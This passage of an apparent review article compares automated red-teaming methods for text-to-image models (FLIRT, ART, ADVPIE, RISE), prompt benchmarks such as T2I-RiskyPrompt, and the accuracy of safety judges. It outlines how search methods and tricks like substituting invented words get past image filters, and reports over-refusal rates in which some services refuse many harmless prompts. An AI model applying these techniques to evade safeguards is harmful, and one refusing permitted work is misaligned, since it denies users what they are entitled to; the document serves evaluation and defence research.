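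| Model | Scoring rule: success | Scoring rule: distinct | Replace newest: success | Replace newest: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85 | 57 | 63 | 94 |
| SLD weak | 79 | 72 | 61 | 97 |
| SLD medium | 91 | 31 | 50 | 97 |
| SLD strong | 85 | 38 | 39 | 96 |
| SLD maximum | 41 | 89 | 33 | 97 |

An older method without the feedback loop succeeded only 14% to 34% of the time. But FLIRT's highest success rates are misleading because they count the same prompt every time the language model repeats it. Against the medium setting of SLD, the scoring rule found at most about 310 different prompts that worked. The simpler rule found at least 460, even though its success rate was barely half as high. The simpler rule's result is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a model fails.

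The same classifiers guided the search and scored its results, so the language model may have learned to write prompts whose pictures Q16 wrongly flags. Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of classifier errors by flipping up to 20% of the labels at random, and the scoring rule still did best. But random flips don't test for consistent errors, which a search can exploit by returning repeatedly to a type of harmless picture that Q16 always flags.

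By default, FLIRT also doesn't try to make its prompts read as harmless. Perspective API rated 83% of the prompts it found for the unconstrained model as toxic. Adding the low-toxicity objective reduced this to 7%, but the success rate fell from 93% to 54%. The 7% is weak evidence that the prompts look innocent, since Perspective API flagged almost none of the Nibbler prompts either.

### ART: a guide, a writer and judges

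*ART* (2024), short for "automatic red-teaming", argues that most users mean no harm, so tests should concentrate on safe prompts that produce harmful images. It leaves FLIRT out of its comparison on the grounds that all of FLIRT's prompts are openly harmful.

In ART, a vision-language model called the guide receives a prompt and the picture generated from it, and suggests how to bring the picture closer to a chosen category of harm. A language model called the writer revises the prompt accordingly. After 50 rounds, a set of classifiers called the judges checks the prompts and pictures. A prompt counts as safe only if all four text classifiers pass it. Six image classifiers examine five pictures from each safe prompt, and a flag from any classifier on any picture counts as a success.

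The developers trained the guide and the writer on about 15,600 prompts from Lexica, the source of I2P, that had passed the text classifiers but produced a flagged picture. They tested ART on three versions of Stable Diffusion without safety mechanisms, with 255 prompts for each of I2P's seven categories. On average, 56% of the prompts succeeded on version 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on the larger XL. On version 1.5, 88% of the prompts passed all the text classifiers.

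These rates don't measure the risk to ordinary users. The program gives the writer a target harm, so in the contest's terms its prompts are closer to subversive than benign. The developers also tested 255 ordinary photo captions, which are closer to what people type, and 6% counted as successes. Some of those must be false alarms, since each caption gave six classifiers five chances to flag something.

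The classifiers disagreed widely. In the violence category, on version 1.5, Q16 flagged 400 of the 1,185 pictures, while Stable Diffusion's image checker flagged 24. If a picture counts as unsafe when any classifier flags it, the most sensitive classifier largely determines the result.

### One search method, three success rates

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced ADVPIE in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*. In this method, one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to another model's assessment of the text and picture. They compared it with FLIRT, ART and Groot, an older method that rewords openly harmful prompts. The table gives the success rates on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained for safety. Gemma, like LlavaGuard, is a vision-language model, and SafeSearch is a Google service for detecting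 explicit images.

| Method | Gemma | LlavaGuard | SafeSearch | Majority of 3 people | At least 1 of 3 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 11.55% | 9.35% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 21.0% |
| ART | 21.33% | 15.88% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 21.5% |
| FLIRT | 33.26% | 24.14% | 0.08% | 6.0% | 24.5% |
| ADVPIE | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% | 11.5% | 34.0% |

In the three columns for automatic judges, a prompt succeeds if OpenAI's moderation service allows the text and the judge flags at least one of three pictures. The rates are averages over 11 categories of harm. FLIRT's published percentages are consistent with 600 prompts per category, or 6,600 in all, if prompts rejected by the moderation service count as failures. On that basis, FLIRT had 2,195 successes with Gemma as the judge, 1,593 with LlavaGuard and five with SafeSearch.

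Much of the gap comes from differences in what the judges detect. Ma and colleagues note that SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content. More than half of FLIRT's successes, as judged by Gemma, were in deception, hate and spam, which SafeSearch mostly doesn't cover. Some of the categories are also very broad. The political one includes anything that may influence a campaign, and its examples include voting and flags. A judge that applied this definition literally would mark an ordinary picture of a polling station as unsafe.

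The categories only partly explain why the counts differ. Even for sexual content and violence alone, Gemma counted 85 successes, LlavaGuard 82 and SafeSearch three. Either SafeSearch misses many harmful pictures or the other two flag many harmless ones.

Ma and colleagues also had three people judge 220 prompt-image pairs for each method. For these columns, a person had to find the prompt harmless and the picture harmful. The rates count single pictures, so they should be somewhat lower than rates that allow any of three. FLIRT succeeded on 24.5% of the pairs according to at least one person, on 6% according to a majority and on none according to all three. People's judgments therefore vary almost as much as the classifiers', even though these three had discussed examples beforehand to align their standards. (A later section covers how human labels can be used to correct a classifier's count.)

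The choice of judge also changes which method wins. FLIRT comes first with Gemma as the judge, ADVPIE comes first with LlavaGuard, and ADVPIE and Groot tie with SafeSearch. Gemma isn't a neutral judge, because it supplied the feedback that guided ADVPIE. Ma and colleagues also changed FLIRT's language model and scoring rule, so the version tested isn't quite the original. ADVPIE has its clearest lead when judged by the majority of people, which is better evidence for the method than any of the automatic scores.

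### People and machines as searchers

Automated search is far faster. One round of ART takes about 20 seconds, so the 1,785 prompts for one image model take around ten hours. In Nibbler's first round, five raters each spent about five minutes on every pair, so the checking alone took over 600 hours.

Human participants in Adversarial Nibbler came up with methods the organizers hadn't listed. Some told the model to leave something out, which made it more likely to appear. Others exploited gaps in the models' knowledge of religious customs. By contrast, FLIRT's scoring rule often led it to repeat whatever had already worked.

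Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, tried to combine the two. Four rounds of the contest had collected 3,748 different prompts. The team chose 1,000 of them, identified seven strategies in the participants' notes, and had four language models rewrite each prompt using each strategy. This produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing.

The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, which Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues present as a dramatic gain in diversity. But the new set is almost 28 times as large, and one of the seven strategies was to swap place names. A control set of 1,050 prompts, written from the strategies without human examples, already named 130 places. Naming a place also doesn't require knowing what would offend people there, and the team acknowledges that some of the prompts may rely on stereotypes.

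They describe the success rate as comparable to the original's, although the three classifiers point in different directions:

| Judge | Original prompts | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 41% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 15% | 36% |
| Q16 | 18% | 12% |

The comparison is unfair to the expanded set because participants had picked out the original images as harmful, while the new ones were not selected this way. The classifiers also suit some of the harms poorly. The image checker flagged 41% of the new images in the bias category, slightly more than in the sexual category, but it wasn't measuring stereotypes, because its stored concepts are all sexual.

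A more direct way to widen the cultural range is to recruit people elsewhere. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, using an interface modeled on Nibbler's. They collected 26,139 prompt-image pairs from 524 people, while the Nibbler data they used for comparison contained 3,025 pairs from 104 people. Some of the harms don't fit existing safety categories. Participants in Nigeria, for instance, objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft. None of the classifiers discussed here was designed to detect that, and a language model asked to vary Nibbler's prompts would be unlikely to produce such an example.

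The participants received $120 to $150 each on average, or about $2.40 to $3 per pair, excluding staff costs. The work was also psychologically hard on participants. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counselor, about 39% of the students used the service.

ART's developers cite participants' welfare, expense, and the cultural bias of human evaluators as reasons to automate. Automation spares people from seeing thousands of disturbing pictures, but it doesn't remove the bias. The developers note that the raters who labeled Q16's training images were mostly North American, and that three researchers from Asia labeled the training images for two of ART's other classifiers.

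*Going PLACES* has validity problems too. In Ghana and Nigeria, the universities paid per prompt, which may have encouraged weak submissions, and the research team urged participants to write longer and more complex prompts than they might have otherwise. But teachers at the participants' universities checked the submissions, and they were more likely than Nibbler's 14 raters to know the local norms a picture might break.

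## T2I-RiskyPrompt: rebuilding the fixed list

Search methods and contests look for prompts that existing lists lack. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind UnlearnDiffAtk, tried to build a better list. They complained that I2P and its successors cover few kinds of risk, rely on unchecked labels, and include many prompts that seldom produce anything risky. Their T2I-RiskyPrompt is still a fixed set of prompts, but people checked that each one produces the kind of image it should test for.

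### From 12,251 prompts to 6,432

T2I-RiskyPrompt derives six categories of risk, with 14 subcategories, from the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies. Pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities overlap with I2P's categories, while copyright infringement and political sensitivity are new. Some definitions are broad. The political category includes any picture of a public official, and the subcategory for blood includes medical pictures. "Risky" therefore means content an operator might not want, even if it is harmless.

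For pornography, violence and disturbing content, the team reused existing lists, including I2P. For copyright, GPT-4o received pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies, and wrote about five prompts for each. For illegal activities, it named visual elements associated with the crimes and combined them at random. This produced 12,251 prompts, which then went through five steps:

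1. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt in at most 70 tokens, adding detail and emphasizing the risk category. It refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the team trained a LLaMA 3 model on the other rewrites and used that instead.
2. A program discarded any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another prompt exceeded 0.8.
3. GPT-4o assigned the categories, and people checked them.
4. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 each made two images from every prompt. People removed the prompts whose images lacked the intended risky content.
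5. People wrote down what made each remaining image risky, such as a visible wound.

The result was 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky images. If all those images came from the fourth step, the surviving prompts produced risky images there about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many prompts each step removed, so it's unclear whether the list shrank mainly because prompts were repetitive or because they didn't work.

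Rewriting the prompts to emphasize the risk category probably also made I2P's harmless-sounding prompts explicit. The new list is therefore a better test of how a model handles open requests for unsafe images than of whether it produces them by accident.

### Effectiveness and perplexity

A prompt's *effectiveness* is the share of its images that are risky. To compare lists, Zhang and colleagues made one image per prompt with each of eight open models. They used only the four categories that the lists share, and judged pornography with a CLIP-based filter and the other categories with Q16. The comparison included Unsafe Diffusion (another set of prompts from Lexica), T2ISafety (a benchmark by Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), and T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora, which were made for video models.

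| List | Prompts in full list | Perplexity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 2,587 | 32.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 434 | 2,511 | 45.5% |
| T2ISafety | about 70,000 | 2,613 | 51.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 4,400 | 3,143 | 52.5% |
| SafeSora | 3,488 | 1,891 | 55.1% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6,432 | 86 | 74.1% |

T2I-RiskyPrompt should score higher than I2P because its prompts were filtered for success. But it still leads when the two models used for the filtering, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, are excluded, averaging 73.0% to I2P's 33.5%.

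Ineffective prompts make a protected model look safer than it is. Suppose a safety mechanism prevents half of all risky images. With this same mechanism, 16% of the protected model's images will be risky on a list with 32% effectiveness, and 37% will be on a list with 74% effectiveness.

A simple correction is to divide by the unconstrained model's result, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) do in *Six-CD*:

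$$p_{\text{removed}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

$n_{\text{before}}$ is the number of unwanted images without the mechanism, and $n_{\text{after}}$ is the number with it. In the example, the answer is 50% on either list.

Ren and colleagues also offer subsets of effective prompts, 991 for harm and 1,539 for nudity. A prompt qualifies if at least four of its five images are unsafe, which depends partly on luck. A prompt with a true rate of 60% would qualify 34% of the time. They compared up to nine safety mechanisms on the full sets and the subsets, and the corrected results had a correlation of 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. If researchers apply the correction, using only effective prompts mostly just reduces computation. Individual results can still change a lot, though. The nudity figure for SEGA, a guidance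 method, rose from 39% on the full set to 58% on the subset. The paper labels these figures as the share of unwanted images removed, but they look more like the share remaining, because Forget-Me-Not, a weak method in other tests, gets 94%. The correlation is the same either way.

*Perplexity*, which is higher for less probable text, is defined for a text of $n$ tokens as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

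where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token $w_i$ after the ones before it. A perplexity of 86 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 86 equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't state which language model they used, or whether 2,587 and 86 are means or medians. A few garbled prompts can raise a mean enormously while hardly affecting a median, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

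T2I-RiskyPrompt takes low perplexity as a sign of clear meaning and argues that prompts on the older lists produce risky images mainly through ambiguity and chance. Perplexity can't establish that, because people who use image generators often type strings of keywords and artists' names, which are improbable as English but usable as prompts. Text that one language model has just rewritten will also usually have low perplexity under another.

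### Are more capable models riskier?

For the main results, Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if either was risky. The table keeps their ordering of the eight models from least to most capable at generating images, which they based on a ranking published with HiDream, one of the eight. The first column of results covers all 14 subcategories and uses the team's own judge. The other two columns come from the comparison of lists above. All figures are percentages.

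| Model | New list, either of two images | New list, one image | I2P, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 33.6 |
| PixArt-α | 77.4 | 69.9 | 33.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0 | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 | 88.9 | 75.8 | 23.1 |
| CogView4 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 25.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3 | 78.5 | 32.1 |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8 | 85.3 | 57.4 |
| HiDream | 90.3 | 76.5 | 22.4 |

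Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first column that more capable models tend to be riskier, but the pattern is strong only on the list they built. There, the rank correlation between ability and risk, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite, is 0.81 in the first column and 0.79 in the second. On I2P it is −0.33, and HiDream, the most capable model, has the lowest score. On the other four lists it is between −0.31 and 0.26.

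The fourth filtering step is an obvious possible cause. It kept prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and the team then ranked those two models using the same random seeds. This can't be the whole explanation, because dropping both models from the first column raises the correlation among the other six to 0.94. The filter could also favor recent models in general, because it removed prompts that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 couldn't turn into the intended picture, including any that would have produced risky images only on an older model. I2P has the opposite bias, since its prompts came from early users of Stable Diffusion. A fairer ranking would need prompts chosen without regard to which models they work on.

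Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models are riskier because they follow instructions better, which is plausible for some subcategories. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the requested logo for 74% of prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 for 98%, and drawing a logo correctly requires a capable model. For explicit pornography, however, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the requested content for 98% of prompts, HiDream for 78% and PixArt-α for only 21%. The team infers that some developers suppressed pornography in training and neglected other risks.

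T2ISafety reports different results. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and found Stable Diffusion XL the safest on toxic content, with 83% of its images safe, while PixArt-α was second from last with 50%. They single out PixArt-α as prone to sexual content, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it produced unusually little of it. They also conclude that newer models aren't necessarily safer, which is a weaker claim than that better models are riskier.

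The judges are another source of doubt. Zhang and colleagues gave a small vision-language model a written description of the risky content in each prompt's images and asked whether the new image contained that content. They report 91.8% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for Q16. But Q16 scored 0.2% on logos, which suggests that the test contained only risky images. If so, 91.8% is the judge's recall, and a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The judge also looks only for the described content, so an image may count as safe if a protected model replaces one kind of unsafe content with another.

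### Nine safety mechanisms on one model

The team then added nine safety mechanisms to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three guide generation (a negative prompt, SLD and SAFREE), three edit the cross-attention layers (UCE, RECE and SPEED), and three retrain the model (SafetyDPO, MACE and TRCE). The team tested whether each could suppress pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities at once, and covered copyright and politics in separate tests. Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of prompts that still produced a risky image. They also report FID, which here measures how far ordinary pictures moved from the original model's, for the four-category test.

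| Mechanism | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Copyright | Political | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 74 | 85 | 74 | 83 | 91 | – |
| Negative prompt | 86 | 25 | 49 | 39 | 57 | 66 | 15.8 |
| SLD | 87 | 18 | 39 | 32 | 65 | 64 | 14.9 |
| SAFREE | 88 | 23 | 47 | 34 | 55 | 67 | 17.6 |
| UCE | 62 | 38 | 73 | 44 | 55 | 24 | 16.6 |
| RECE | 40 | 20 | 51 | 29 | – | – | 23.1 |
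| SPEED | 67 | 36 | 80 | 51 | 85 | 20 | 21.8 |
| SafetyDPO | 46 | 18 | 30 | 32 | – | – | 15.8 |
| MACE | 19 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 28 | 1 | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3 | 11 | 30 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 12.1 |

No mechanism did well on every measure. MACE was the strongest in four of the six categories but did the most damage to ordinary pictures. TRCE did the least damage and almost eliminated pornography, but two fifths of the prompts for illegal activities still worked. The dashes for copyright and politics mark methods whose training collapsed and left an unusable model.

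SLD's score for pornography is surprisingly poor. In Li and colleagues' test, it cut unsafe sexual images by 70%, from 61% to 18%. Here it cut the failure rate by only 10%, from 98% to 87%. Part of the difference arises because a prompt counts as a failure here if either of its two images is unsafe, but if the two images are independent, the cut per image is still only about 24%. The prompts are also more explicit, and SLD had to steer away from ten keywords for each of several concepts at once. Ren and colleagues found that guidance methods largely fail when they have to suppress more than 50 celebrities or characters, because one text can't represent so many concepts. Dividing by a baseline therefore doesn't make results from different lists interchangeable, even if it works well within one list.

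### Other ways to build a list

Li and colleagues collected about 70,000 user-written prompts from public archives, but they evaluate models on only 2,669 of them. These cover toxicity, privacy and fairness, which includes whether a neutral prompt yields people of different races. The team put much of its effort into the judge, a vision-language model trained on images that people had labeled. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 on toxic content, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o. On three image sets from other researchers, the judge's score fell to about 0.7.

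*Six-CD* also measures whether a model that has lost an unwanted concept still draws the rest of the prompt. A model that has lost Iron Man should still draw the fireworks when asked for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake. In Ren and colleagues' example, the fireworks disappeared too. The score compares the image with the prompt minus the unwanted concept, so a removal method can't score well by returning an unrelated picture.

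*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tests filters and search methods separately, using prompts and images that people labeled. This helps a developer see whether a failure came from a weak filter or a strong search.

*InGuard* includes a prompt list, RevGen, made by having a vision-language model describe real images from the internet. The prompts were not filtered by whether they worked on a particular generator, so RevGen avoids the problem with T2I-RiskyPrompt's ranking. On five current open models, RevGen's pornographic prompts produced flagged images 31% to 77% of the time, compared with 3% to 16% for I2P's and 11% to 55% for Six-CD's. RevGen's own developers made this comparison, but it suggests that a low I2P score is now weak evidence about a new model's safety mechanism.

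Adding categories doesn't help if the label depends on the viewer. Zhang and colleagues gave their raters standard definitions to reduce cultural differences. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuRSE-Bench* that a single label merely hides whose view it represents. They wrote 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most places but cause offense in one region, each based on at least two documented sources. On a ten-point scale, a language model judging the scenes without cultural context rated them 0.82 points less harmful than one playing an expert on the region. The two largely agreed on prompts that are harmful anywhere. Some gap was inevitable, because Jang and colleagues chose scenes that look harmless to outsiders, and the judges read descriptions rather than generated pictures. But native speakers also confirmed the harm, so a list with one label per prompt would miss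 real offenses.

### Harmless prompts that models refuse

A service that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any list of risky prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt uses FID to check for damage to image quality, but only on everyday captions, which filters are unlikely to refuse. Harmless prompts that resemble risky ones would be a better test, because filters are more likely to refuse them by mistake.

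Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, made 4,600 of these prompts, such as a request to illustrate a Minecraft tutorial about blowing up buildings with fireworks. A language model wrote them, largely by adapting questions that chatbots tend to wrongly refuse, and removed any it classified as harmful. People checked samples of the prompts that passed and found that over 92% were harmless in every category. The team kept the prompts that Chameleon, an open model, often refused, and also wrote 1,785 openly harmful counterparts.

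The table gives results for 1,800 of the harmless prompts and for the harmful set. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or produces a harmless image.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
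| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal and describe the trade-off as fundamental. DALL-E 3 is an exception in their table. When accessed through the developer interface, it refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and still handled the harmful ones better. Some filters are also inaccurate. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 73% of the harmless prompts but only 58% of the harmful ones.

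These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the team selected prompts that look suspicious. Not every refusal was a mistake, either. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing, a majority of three vision-language models found harmful content in 11% of the results from supposedly harmless prompts. The rate was at most 3.2% in each of RevGen's harmless categories. Some RevGen prompts describe characters that only resemble a protected character, to test whether a filter can tell the difference.

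### What a better list can settle, and how it wears out

A fixed list is good for comparing models on known risks because every model is tested on the same prompts. Some conclusions also hold on different lists. Li and colleagues tested four concept erasure and guidance methods with their own prompts and judge, and MACE also came first in that test. Developers can also use a list to check whether an update has brought back an old failure.

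The list can't show whether a search would find other prompts that make a model fail. Suppose a protected model produced only clean images from all 6,432 prompts, and those prompts were a random sample of what the same procedure could generate. The failure rate for prompts from that procedure would then be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. This limit wouldn't apply to prompts that someone had chosen because they make the model fail. A list ten times longer would lower the limit, but it still wouldn't apply to those prompts.

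Zhang and colleagues built a keyword filter from words in their own prompts, including every politician, company and cartoon character named there. It cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's failure rate from 79% to 12%, more than any other single filter they tried. They then took 700 prompts from the list and altered them with MMA-Diffusion, which replaces risky words with invented ones. The failure rate with the filter in place rose from 2% to 64%. The filter relied on the list's vocabulary, so a developer who tested it only on the list would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

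Developers can fit a system to any published list in this way, even without intending to. InGuard's classifier was trained on RevGen prompts, and the system reached a safety rate of 98% to 99% on other RevGen prompts. Its developers made sure that no source image supplied prompts to both sets, which prevents simple memorization. But both sets came from the same procedure, so the score doesn't show how the system would handle prompts written in another way. The earlier use of I2P for training raises the same problem.

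Lists also become outdated as models change, as I2P's low rates on current models show. Jin and colleagues run a leaderboard to which other researchers can submit new prompt sets, and Jang and colleagues restrict access to their prompts. Zhang and colleagues could rerun their filter on newer generators. But restricted access makes results harder for outsiders to check, and a model's score on a renewed list can't be compared with scores on the old one unless someone retests the older models.

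## RISE: what remains when people check the images

Most of the success rates so far come from automatic judges, and only a few teams, such as Chin and colleagues, had people look at the flagged images. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) labeled images from commercial services by hand, measured how well the usual judges matched those labels, and rescored several earlier search methods. Their method, also called RISE, searches for general instructions that help a language model write test prompts, then uses the best instructions to write many prompts.

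The team works at White Circle, a Paris startup. Its *Control AI Safety* page advertises automated red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and safeguards for AI products. The company therefore benefits if customers believe that image services fail and that older testing methods miss the failures. It also has ties to the firms it tested, since Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, lists leaders from OpenAI and DeepMind among its backers.

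### The labeled images

Team members labeled about 1,300 images from several services and categories of harm. They marked each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as failures. This standard for counting a failure is stricter than in most earlier studies, which count a borderline image as a failure whenever a classifier's score passes the threshold.

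RISE uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its automatic judge, with written criteria for each category. The researchers revised the criteria in pilot runs after inspecting false alarms, then froze them before the reported comparisons, apart from "minor adjustments" for some services. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as a violation.

The people who labeled the images didn't use these criteria. They received minimal guidance, with no detailed rubric or examples, so some disagreements between Gemini and the labels may reflect different definitions of a violation.

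The team measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average share of annotator pairs who gave an image the same label, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means pairs agreed 75% of the time. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. For DALL·E 3's images, kappa was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Even colleagues at one company often disagreed about what counts as explicit, so no judge could match all of them.

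The choice of images probably inflates Gemini's measured recall. The team selected the main nudity set by Gemini's scores and took extra images from the top range, so unsafe images with low scores are underrepresented. The search that produced many of the images also favored those that Gemini scored highly, so unsafe images of kinds that Gemini scores low had little chance of entering the set. Selecting by score doesn't distort Gemini's precision, which depends only on images above the threshold.

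### What the usual judges miss and invent

The table gives precision and recall for nudity. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model that some earlier search methods used as a judge. Nano Banana is Google's line of image models, and Leonardo.ai is a more permissive commercial service.

| Service | Explicit images | Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
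| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.19 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.81 |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.87 |

On DALL·E 3, NudeNet's figures are consistent with it flagging six images, four of them real violations, and missing another 49 violations. Its precision was 0.67, but with only six flagged images, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, whereas the low recall is much better established.

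NudeNet did far better on Leonardo.ai, where it found more than half of the violations. The stricter services probably check each finished image before showing it. They remove the obvious nudity that a body-part detector like NudeNet would recognize, so testers see only the violations that are hard to detect.

If a set of images contains $V$ true violations, the number that a judge flags is

$$\text{flagged} = V \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

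The next table applies this to 100 true violations, using the DALL·E 3 figures. CLIP-NSFW is a small classifier built on CLIP.

| Judge | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8 | 92 | 4 | 12 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 11 | 89 | 33 | 44 |
| Q16 | 57 | 43 | 154 | 211 |
| InternVL2 | 79 | 21 | 147 | 226 |
| Gemini | 70 | 30 | 34 | 104 |

A developer who relied on NudeNet would see 12 failures and conclude that the service was about eight times safer than it is. With InternVL2, the developer would see 226 failures, but nearly two thirds of those images are harmless. Gemini's total is almost exactly right, but only because its 34 false alarms, a third of the images it flagged, roughly offset the 30 violations it missed.

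Q16's precision on this set is no better than chance. 28% of the images were explicit, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 0.28, slightly above Q16's 0.27. Researchers don't mainly use Q16 to detect nudity, but it did little better on the other categories. For graphic violence on DALL·E 3, it caught all 25 violations by flagging about 104 of the 130 images.

These results don't carry over directly to the older studies of Stable Diffusion, where violations were more common and more blatant. When Chin and colleagues had people check flagged images from all of I2P, the reviewers rejected only 8%. Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the judge doesn't change. Gemini wrongly flagged about 13% of the DALL·E 3 images that weren't explicit. If it did the same on a set where only 1% of images were violations, about 95% of its flags would be false. This estimate is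 pessimistic because the labeled set contained many near misses, and most ordinary images are easier to classify.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of judge. *RISE* tested Gemini on a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images and found a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.59 at a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gave perfect precision but a recall of 0.09. If 100 images were violations, Gemini would flag about 130 images at the lower threshold and 9 at the higher one. Ma and colleagues found a similar spread across three judges, with success rates for FLIRT on FLUX of 49%, 41% and 0.9%.

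Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with a newer or larger model wouldn't necessarily help. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 13 other vision-language models as judges on 582 labeled images. GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly all of them, but at a threshold of 0.7 it detected only 30% of the violations. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini detected 81%, with a precision of 0.76. Each judge needs its own threshold, and setting it requires human labels.

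### Earlier methods, scored again

The rescoring covers three methods that train a language model to write test prompts: Curiosity-driven red teaming, FGPI and RPG-RT. Kharlapenko and colleagues first ran each method with its original judge or a similar one, then scored the resulting images with Gemini.

| Method | Image model | Success by its own measure | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
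| Curiosity | FLUX.2 with a permissive filter | 100% | 0% of images |
| FGPI | FLUX.2 with a permissive filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

Only the FGPI row uses the same denominator on both sides. The paper gives no count for Curiosity's 100%. For RPG-RT, the 52% is a share of prompts but the 0.3% is a share of images, which exaggerates the drop. Each of the 33 prompts led to 30 images, and the three flagged images could have come from one to three prompts. The success rate per prompt therefore fell from 52% to between 3% and 9%, which is still a large drop.

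Gemini's errors are unlikely to explain the drops. Gemini would have had to miss dozens of FGPI's successes and find only five, yet it recognized at least 70% of the nudity violations on every service in the table above. That recall was measured on White Circle's images, though, and other methods may produce violations that look different.

The rescored images came from new runs of each method, so the published results themselves have not been rechecked.

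Kharlapenko and colleagues call these reproductions "best effort". FGPI's developers had released no usable code, so the team rebuilt the method from its description. They tested it only on FLUX.2, so the 85.71% that its developers reported on DALL·E 3 remains untested. For RPG-RT, the team had the code but not the ten hand-picked prompts used in the original DALL·E 3 test, so they substituted 33 others. The RPG-RT reproduction does seem sound on an open model, where it reached 75%, compared with a published 77%.

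Three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open models in the new runs, close to their published rates. But on DALL·E 3 all three scored zero according to both their own judges and people, so a bad judge can't explain the result. Either the commercial service was harder to defeat, or its operator had fixed the weaknesses that these methods once used.

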